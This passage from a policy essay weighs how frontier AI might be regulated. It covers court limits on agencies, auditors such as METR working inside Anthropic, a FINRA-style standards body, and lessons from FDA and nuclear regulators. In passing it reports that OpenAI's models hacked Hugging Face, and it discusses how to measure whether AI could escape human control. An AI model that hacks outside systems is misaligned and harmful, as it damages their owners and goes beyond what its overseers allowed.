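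*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) also affects SAFE in particular, because the Supreme Court said in that case that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic importance. An official could not easily use a general duty to promote safety to set a speed limit for the whole AI industry. SAFE's sponsors have written that power into the bill explicitly, which makes it more likely to survive a court challenge and gives voters a chance to object before anyone uses it. A company could still argue that Congress had handed over too much discretion, although the court has rarely struck down a law for that reason.

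Judicial review protects companies better than it protects the public. A developer whose model the government blocks has an obvious injury. Someone who fears a model the government has allowed usually has to show a concrete injury of their own. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed doctors' challenge to the FDA's relaxed rules for an abortion pill because the rules had not harmed them. Courts also seldom force an agency to use its enforcement powers. They are therefore more likely to correct a mistaken refusal than a mistaken approval.

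### A regulator the president can dismiss

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from politics by allowing the president to dismiss them only for neglect or misconduct. It would be very difficult to give that protection to the single head of an AI agency, because the president must be free to dismiss one person who runs an agency with significant executive power. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and a year later it did the same for the director of a housing finance regulator.

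Commissions with several members had stronger protection against dismissal under a 1935 precedent. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of labour, civil service and product safety boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. That December it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about whether to overturn the precedent. Any protection that commissions keep would not extend to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will.

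The court singled out the Federal Reserve in a 2025 order, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own history. An AI regulator would not have that history, however powerful it became, so Congress should not count on the courts to give it the same independence.

Congress also could not simply leave the final decision to career scientists. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that patent judges, who also work within the Commerce Department, could not make final decisions for the government unless a superior appointed by the president could review them. If Congress let CAISI's experts decide whether to approve or block a model, their decisions would probably need the same kind of review. A political appointee could then approve a model the experts thought dangerous, or block one they had cleared.

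A president who disliked a federal agency's decisions could replace the people at the top, which limits how far safety advocates could entrench themselves there. But a president could also use the agency against a company that had annoyed the White House, or tell it never to block anything. Congress could make either kind of interference harder to hide by requiring the experts to publish their assessment before the secretary decided, and the secretary to explain any disagreement in writing. A company could cite that explanation in court, and voters could use it to judge the president.

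## Private auditors and an industry self-regulator

A president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary, but not the staff of a private group that tests AI models. Two of the three bills before Congress would grant such groups an official role, and in 2026 AI companies began giving some of them access without waiting for a law. Safety organisations could therefore gain part of a veto even if none of their staff joined a government.

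### What a failed audit would do

In the simplest design, a government licenses several independent verification organisations, and each developer hires one to test its models. A scientific panel set up by the United Nations lists a version of this, called "regulatory markets", among its options for controlling advanced AI, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

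A tester's power depends mainly on what happens to a model that fails. If a developer needs a certificate before release, the tester can keep the model off the market by refusing to issue one, which is effectively a veto. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, evaluators could only have alerted the Commerce Department. A tester that can only publish its findings relies on someone more powerful to act on them.

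A developer that chooses and pays its own tester can look for a lenient one. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Drug companies' fees also pay for much of the FDA's work, but a drug company can't seek US approval from another agency.

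A government could prevent this kind of shopping by assigning the testers itself, or by withdrawing the licence of any tester that passed a dangerous model. It would then need officials who could judge the testers' work and resist political pressure. CAISI would be the natural choice, but its staff were reporting informally to a White House office in November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

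Testers also have little to test against, unlike a building inspector, who can measure a staircase and look up the rule. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Talk of "auditing" is therefore somewhat premature. Until better methods exist, auditors will rely heavily on their own judgement about this kind of risk, so it matters who they are.

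### From promises to a deadline

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out this line as the essay's most important admission.

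The White House accord followed on 29 September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

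Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. To meet it, a company must choose its own auditor in less than four weeks, which favours firms it already knows. An unfavourable audit would not oblige the company to do anything, but the administration, which had shut down Claude Fable 5 in an evening, might respond to it.

### An AI version of FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan in July. He wanted a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokers. FINRA's members pay for it, and it can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and hears appeals against its decisions.

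In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed starting with a voluntary scheme. Companies would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Models below the frontier would be exempt, but the rules would cover all frontier models, including foreign and openly released ones.

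Industry would provide most of the watchdog's funding, because top researchers and large-scale tests are expensive. Most board members would be independent, and the board would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog working before the end of the year.

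Hassabis's plan is vague about enforcement. The only explicit sanction is exclusion from the US market, and he doesn't mention fines or appeals. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, reads the plan as including a power to withdraw certificates, which would matter if a model proved dangerous after release. Hassabis wrote only that companies would work with the body to fix serious problems found later.

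He also doesn't specify who would appoint the board, and its independent majority could have almost any outlook. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for 2018, but Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun dismisses the idea. Whoever chose between them would largely determine how cautious the body was. FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

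The plan had influential support. Amodei endorsed a FINRA-like body on 15 August. In June he had proposed a government veto modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, The Decoder reported. Altman also wanted an organisation that could certify companies and limit access to dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Trump administration was considering its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop and the SEC would oversee.

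The heads of three leading AI companies agree, which is a reason to examine who would benefit. The companies would fund the body, hold some of its seats and, at first, help design its tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. A newcomer that reached the frontier would need approval for its model from an organisation with its rivals on the board.

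Government oversight would limit this, and the law might require it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not exercise government power unsupervised. An AI self-regulator that could keep a company's main product off the market would be open to the same legal challenge. The federal overseer would then make the final decision, and a president might be able to influence that overseer.

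| | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the September accord | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | Anthropic | The company that hires it | The US government |
| Who pays | Mostly donors in the past | The company that hires it | Mostly the industry |
| What it sees | Internal tools and unpublished information | Whatever the company agrees to show | Frontier models before release |
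| What failure leads to | A published opinion, with redactions | A finding for the company to act on | Nothing binding at first, later exclusion from the US market |

### Who the auditors are

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It said that talks had begun with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked in July. OpenAI had brought in METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, to examine that incident. Apollo Research and Transluce, two more small testing groups, are plausible candidates to audit the other companies.

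Many of these people come from the circle that critics of a safety veto have in mind. METR grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has relied mainly on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. It has said it doesn't charge companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Redwood, SecureBio, Apollo and FAR.AI have all received grants from Open Philanthropy.

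METR has also advocated a policy, though a fairly mild one. In 2023 it promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a company promises in advance to pause if its models become more dangerous than its safeguards can handle. Anthropic was the first to adopt one. METR now checks a company's compliance with a kind of promise that METR helped invent. That gives it useful expertise, but also some reason to want the idea to look successful.

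Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but that rule doesn't cover every connection. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Accenture is far too large to depend on one AI company. However, in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. The group sells services based on Claude, so a harsh report on the model would be awkward for the people selling them.

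Six large companies now need auditors, and the specialist nonprofits are small, so big consulting firms will probably take much of the work. These firms have no history of campaigning for AI safety, which addresses the complaint that auditors are safety advocates but strengthens another complaint about auditors.

### Too close to the advocates or too dependent on the companies

Critics of the safety movement might expect auditors like METR to exaggerate the danger. If a law made their certificates compulsory, a few nonprofits that share donors and friends could hold up any frontier model, though neither voters nor a president would have chosen them. Cotra's point that auditing methods aren't settled adds to this worry, because it would be hard to prove an alarmed auditor wrong.

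Many people inside the field worry that outside testers have too little power over the companies they test. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *AI in the AM* (2026), host Nathan Labenz said these testers have no contract, no rights and no guarantee that anyone will replace them if a company drops them. He said a tester's main concern becomes "I've got to be invited back next time". Labenz had lost his own place on a testing project after taking his concerns to a board.

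Gleave agreed that the companies hold most of the power. FAR.AI's one firm rule is that it will not sign anything restricting what it can say about a model already available to the public. Because the rule covers only released models, it protects FAR.AI's ability to criticise a release but not to prevent one. Gleave also mocked the companies' own assessments, in which "no model is ever high risk" and every result is low or medium.

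He suggested standardising the testers' terms first. Companies and evaluators would agree on a standard number of weeks for testing and on the confidentiality required at each level of access, so that a company couldn't punish a critical tester with worse terms next time. After that, he wanted an organisation that could impose real sanctions, such as the one Hassabis had proposed.

The best evidence so far about how an embedded auditor behaves comes from two reports that METR published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An auditor determined to stop AI would hardly have called the risk low, and one afraid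 of losing its access might have kept quiet about the threshold. METR's conclusions fit neither worry very well, though they come from only one auditor at one unusually willing company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much METR still depended on Anthropic. The company could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions. But readers can't check whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions, and METR itself found much of it open to several interpretations.

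Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to dismiss. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

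The two worries overlap at Anthropic because many of its staff belong to the same circle as its evaluators. An auditor from that circle might be generous to Anthropic because it knows the company's leaders, and strict with Meta because it distrusts the leaders there. A second auditor with a different background would help if it had the same access and published its own conclusions.

If every company paid into a common fund and none could dismiss an auditor, auditors could object without fear of losing their access, but a biased or careless auditor would also be much harder to remove. Somebody other than the companies would need the power to replace auditors, and would have to give public reasons for each replacement.

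### The four-part test, applied to METR

*Who Can Say No?*, which appeared in October, offers a way to tell a real check from a reassuring one. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside an organisation can stop a dangerous system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A satisfactory answer must contain four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, rather than a committee or a job title
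- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that nobody has

The fourth requirement comes partly from banking. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The authors also think Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out what makes those supervisors effective. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea, although anyone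 can easily apply the test.

It suits auditors as well as companies, since the authors want every judgement about an answer to carry "a name, a date and a reason". METR's work at Anthropic has a clear date, because the access began on 15 October 2026, but it is less clear who made each judgement. Six METR employees work inside the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), yet the citation METR supplies for each November report lists only the organisation as author.

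METR only partly passes the test on numbers. Anyone can calculate that its verdict on the July models came about sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. Some of that delay is understandable, since METR's employee-like access began only three weeks before it published. But after sixteen weeks a company may already be training its next model, and a review that arrives then can do little about the last one. The authors put the most value on the number of decisions that changed because somebody objected. METR's doubt about the early warning threshold was an objection, but it came too late to affect how Anthropic handled those models in July.

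METR fails the last requirement, unless openly admitting that it has no power to stop anything counts as passing. It can warn Anthropic and publish, but it can't halt a training run or a release. The paper found no AI company that had explained who outside the company could stop anything. In the paper's terms, METR is an evaluator and not yet a supervisor, so for now it holds no part of a veto.

The proposal would change that by contract, without waiting for a law. An outside supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. An independent body would pay the supervisor from a common fund, and only that body could extend an emergency stop. The contract would take effect once enough companies had signed, so that the first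 to sign would not fall behind the rest.

Anthropic and METR could rehearse such a stop on a minor training run and publish how long it took. A rehearsal would show whether the company's engineers obeyed the order, but not whether its executives would accept one that cost billions of dollars. The authors concede that a company facing such an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work somewhere the contract didn't apply.

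## How US drug and nuclear regulators have used the power to refuse

Drug companies can't opt out of regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and utilities can't build commercial power reactors without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An AI company, by contrast, could withdraw from a contract that lets an outsider stop its work. Campaigners for release approval, which the MONITOR Act would introduce for AI, often cite the two agencies as models. Both have held a veto for decades, long enough to show how officials use it.

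### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA as one of a handful of medical officers. One of her first assignments was to review a company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. An application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence despite constant pressure from the company, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. By one estimate it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

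Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market, but it still reached American patients because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, and that about 20,000 patients took the drug. Some were in early pregnancy, and ten had babies with deformities.

Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA could change or stop their trials. The amendments also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision, so a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. Applications from the drug company Parke-Davis grew from 27 pages for a product in 1938 to 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

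Critics doubt that the new law would have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected the drug when news of its harm broke and might eventually have approved it. It also quotes two drug researchers who believed thalidomide would have met the 1962 rules. Kelsey was right that the evidence was poor, but Americans also benefited from waiting while other countries discovered the danger.

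### Two kinds of error, and who gets the blame

Kelsey avoided a false approval, which lets a harmful product through. The order against Claude Fable 5 appears to have been the opposite error, a false refusal. An example with invented numbers shows how officials choose between the two risks.

Suppose that releasing an AI model would bring a benefit worth 1 unit and that a disaster would cost 1,000. The benefit exceeds the expected cost only if the probability of disaster is below 0.1%. An official who puts the probability at 10% therefore refuses, and one who puts it at 0.01% approves, although they have the same values, apply the same rule and may both be honest.

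Suppose the public would blame officials for all of a disaster but for only a tenth of the benefits lost by refusing. An official who wanted to avoid blame would count the benefit as 0.1, and the threshold would fall to 0.01%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.05% would then refuse a model that the public would be better off having. Incentives can also raise the threshold, because an official who expects to have left office before anything goes wrong might count only a tenth of the harm from a disaster.

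| What the official takes into account | Approves if the probability of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| All of the benefit and all of the cost | 0.1% |
| A tenth of the benefit and all of the cost | 0.01% |
| All of the benefit and a tenth of the cost | 1% |

So regulators' beliefs and incentives both matter, and they need different remedies. Replacing a pessimistic regulator with an optimistic one doesn't change a system that punishes only one kind of mistake.

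Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the 1970s, who said that Congress had held too many hearings attacking drug approvals for the agency to count. Schmidt could not find one hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. People harmed by a bad drug can testify, but someone who dies because a good drug wasn't available may never have heard of it.

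### Peltzman's missing drugs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even if the law had not changed, so Peltzman built a model that predicted it from the recent size of the market and the number of drugs already available. The model closely matched the rises and falls before 1962, and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards under the old law. A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

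Doctors' prescribing before 1962 suggests that the missing drugs would have been useful. If advertising had been fooling doctors, they should have prescribed less of each new drug as they gained experience with it, but demand hardly fell. Peltzman estimated that patients were losing $300–400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs, and another $50 million from weaker price competition. On pessimistic assumptions about pre-1962 drugs, the law saved patients $100–150 million that they would have wasted on ineffective ones, but Peltzman thought the true saving was less than half of that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on Americans' spending on medicines.

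At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962, though Peltzman's model had already allowed for that. It also said the number of truly important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. According to Seidman, Peltzman later answered that the criteria for importance were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a statistically significant shift. Officials also objected to putting a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs.

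Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Britain had and America lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but would not argue for any particular drug. Practolol would have been a poor example, because it turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

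The practolol case exposes a weakness in Peltzman's method, though it doesn't refute the estimate, which concerned drugs as a whole. Sales measure what doctors think of a drug, and a popular drug may have a harm that nobody has noticed yet. The main estimate also left out unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which Peltzman covered in a separate study that Seidman calls "highly speculative". The decline in new drugs is therefore much better established than the exact cost.

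The pharmacologist William Wardell made a similar argument, which the FDA found harder to dismiss because he examined individual drugs. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting effective drugs early than it had lost from side effects. FDA staff told Seidman that one cause of the US delay was an official who could block heart drugs on his own, distrusted whatever companies told him, and thought there were enough drugs already. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

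This is the closest either agency has come to what critics fear from a safety advocate with a veto. Industry had plainly not captured the official, but his good faith did not prevent the harm. An FDA colleague thought his attitudes were sound but said he "carried them to extremes". The FDA's managers began to remove such bottlenecks in 1970, and Wardell told Congress in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly. So outsiders helped to correct an overcautious regulator, but it took several years and a comparison with another country's experience.

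### Fees, deadlines and an unpopular approval

Congress changed the FDA's incentives in 1992 by letting it charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers, and by setting targets for how quickly it should decide. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before that law to 9.9 months after a second law in 2012, while approvals rose from about 23 a year to 45. The fees don't explain all of this change, because by then about three quarters of new drugs used at least one special designation or faster route.

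Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a review deadline. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), these drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market later for safety reasons as drugs approved soon after a deadline. In the FDA's own figures, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Carpenter's team rechecked its work and stood by it, CTV News reported. Even if Carpenter is right, his finding is a reason not to rush approvals at the last minute, but it doesn't show that the old delays were worthwhile.

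The fees also give the FDA a reason to stay on good terms with industry, because Congress has to renew them every five years. They currently run until September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*.

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its outside advisers had recommended against it. Biogen had stopped both of its main trials early because they seemed likely to fail. It then reanalyzed the trials with more data and found a small benefit at the high dose in one of them. The FDA asked the advisers whether that trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain.

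The agency approved the drug anyway, on the different ground that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which officials thought was reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned. About four in ten trial patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds, though many had no symptoms. Patient groups had campaigned for approval, and a congressional investigation later criticised the FDA for working too closely with Biogen.

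Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials. Few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Medicare's decision thus limited the effect of a doubtful approval. AI has no equivalent of Medicare, and customers can start paying for a model as soon as a regulator clears it.

The FDA can also move fast when delay has visible victims. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The news reported deaths every day that year, so officials, unusually, had as much reason to fear blame for delaying the vaccines as for approving them.

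### How often a regulator should be wrong

No regulator can avoid both approving bad applications and rejecting good ones, so it has to decide how much of each error to accept. Under the FDA's usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A stricter standard would let through fewer useless drugs but, in trials of the same size, would reject more good ones.

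Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which approval standard would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used data on the damage each disease does and counted the effects of wrong decisions on current and future patients. For pancreatic cancer, the best standard allowed a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving an ineffective drug, about ten times the usual chance. For prostate cancer, the best standard allowed only a 1.2% to 1.5% chance, so the usual standard was too lax.

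The large difference comes from what patients have to lose. Somebody dying of pancreatic cancer risks much more by missing a drug that works than by trying a useless one. An earlier version of the research, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), put the best rate at 16.6% for liver cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease from high blood pressure. The FDA can therefore be too cautious about one disease and not cautious enough about another, so a general complaint about its caution means little.

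This reasoning partly supports the aducanumab decision, since people with Alzheimer's had few alternatives. But a regulator that means to accept weaker evidence should say so before the trials, when nobody knows which company will benefit.

### The nuclear regulator

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1970s because the previous agency had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. In 2012 the commission approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first new power reactors it had authorised for construction in more than thirty years.

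The NRC rarely turned applicants away in those decades. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s because construction was expensive, interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing slowly. The commission made matters worse after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 by imposing new requirements on half-built plants. Nobody can say exactly how many reactors the United States would have built under a more lenient regulator.

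Outright refusals are rare. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo because it lacked information, but left the company free to apply again. Most of the burden on applicants comes before the regulator decides. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said that preparing one application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. It applied at the end of 2016, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customers cancelled their project because the expected price of the electricity had risen, so the long review was only part of NuScale's trouble.

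The NRC has been much more lenient with plants already running. In late 2001, its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and NRC managers let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that managers had allowed the delay largely to save the company money.

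The same agency could therefore be slow to license a new design and reluctant to shut down an old plant. A shutdown costs the plant's owner money every day, and the owner will protest at once. An AI regulator would face the same problem with a model that hospitals and banks already used. It might delay a newcomer's model for months over a modest risk while tolerating a larger risk in a product that many people depended on.

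Politicians have recently pushed the NRC hard to approve reactors. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The Act also cut the hourly fees the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In a separate order, he told the Energy Department to authorise test reactors itself and aim to have three running by July 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had given no cause.

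By December 2025 the NRC's staff had finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned Wyoming reactor in about 18 months, instead of the 27 first scheduled. The review may have been just as thorough, since the old process wasted a lot of time. But commissioners who have watched a president dismiss a colleague have a new reason to approve applications. Serious accidents are so rare that it may take many years to find out whether the faster reviews missed anything.

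### Tabarrok's argument and the problem of capture

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues that politicians have little reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election. They have much stronger reasons to win arms races and to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced to build nuclear weapons. Tabarrok expects AI regulation to follow the same pattern whatever its drafters intend, leaving military AI alone and slowing the uses that would help people.

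Tabarrok's main example of a law that backfired is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Environmentalists won the act, which made the federal government study the effects of its projects. Its procedures now delay solar and wind farms, while some oil and gas projects are exempt. Tabarrok thinks AI safety advocates should expect no better result, especially when they propose permits. The fear they spread also helps people with other aims. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about a threat to human existence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

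Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that advocates know regulation often goes wrong but think having none would be worse. He considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome, and said this had made him question whether his work was helping. He therefore wanted rules that are hard to capture, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal AI systems can do. He also saw an advantage in a simple pause, because a complicated set of tests gives companies more to bargain over.

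Richard Ngo was less reassured. He had seen little serious writing by advocates on how regulatory capture might increase the danger, and he disliked the argument that a bad policy is worth trying because everything else looks hopeless. He feared that very strict rules could lead to totalitarianism, or hand AI to governments that would control it less safely than companies.

Another reader asked why anyone would trust companies that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future, because it affects what they can sell their business for. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil if that would lower the price of the farm. This is a fair point about ordinary losses, but it is weak for a catastrophe that would also destroy the buyers, or cost far more than the company is worth.

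Other readers named regulations that had worked, including the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Tabarrok's example shows that a law can backfire, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The FDA's history also suggests that political pressure can push a regulator either way. Congress made the agency more cautious in 1962 after complaints that it was too lax, and faster in 1992 after complaints that it was too slow. Tabarrok is right that the people who write a law lose control of it, so an advocate who designs a strict AI regulator can't assume that it will stay strict.

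Matthew Barnett made a real version of this calculation in the same discussion. About 0.7% of people die each year, and he assumed that advanced AI could save them. A one-year pause would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. Kokotajlo accepted the figure and thought a well-timed pause would reduce the risk by more than ten times that much. Barnett thought a pause might reduce it by enough but doubted the explanations people had given of how it would help. They agreed on the arithmetic but not on how confident to be that a pause would help, so a regulator's decisions could depend on which of them led it.

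Capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Fifteen of them said that companies gain influence by setting the agenda, which happens before there is any regulator to capture. In 100 articles about AI policy, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The articles came from around the time of four major political events, when lobbying is most intense, so the total is a poor guide to how common capture is in general.

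These findings suggest that the fear of advocates taking over a regulator is too simple. Companies have far more money and staff than safety groups, and they will deal with the regulator every week for as long as it exists. Advocates are likely to have the most influence at the start, when few other people want the jobs or understand the subject. The case of the heart drug official shows that an agency can also come to reflect one person's outlook without any lobbying, which a rule against taking industry money would not have prevented.

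### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell ask in *An FDA for AI?* how well approval regulation would suit frontier models. They find several problems, one of which is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose and stays the same after approval. But a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. If every small update needed approval, the queue would be endless, but if few did, a company could get a mild version approved and then make it more dangerous.

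Carpenter and Ezell also stress how little anyone knows about the possible harms. The FDA can compare a thousand people who took a drug with a thousand who took a placebo. Isakov and colleagues could calculate a best error rate only because such trials exist and the damage from each disease is known. No similar trial can measure how often a new AI model would cause a disaster. An AI official's estimate that the chance is 10% or 0.01% is therefore mostly a judgement, and another expert can't easily show that it is wrong.

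Nuclear power is a closer match to AI, because reactor accidents are also too rare for regulators to estimate their probability by counting them. The NRC aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate that chance by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they know from decades of operation. AI developers have no comparable list of parts and no long record of failures.

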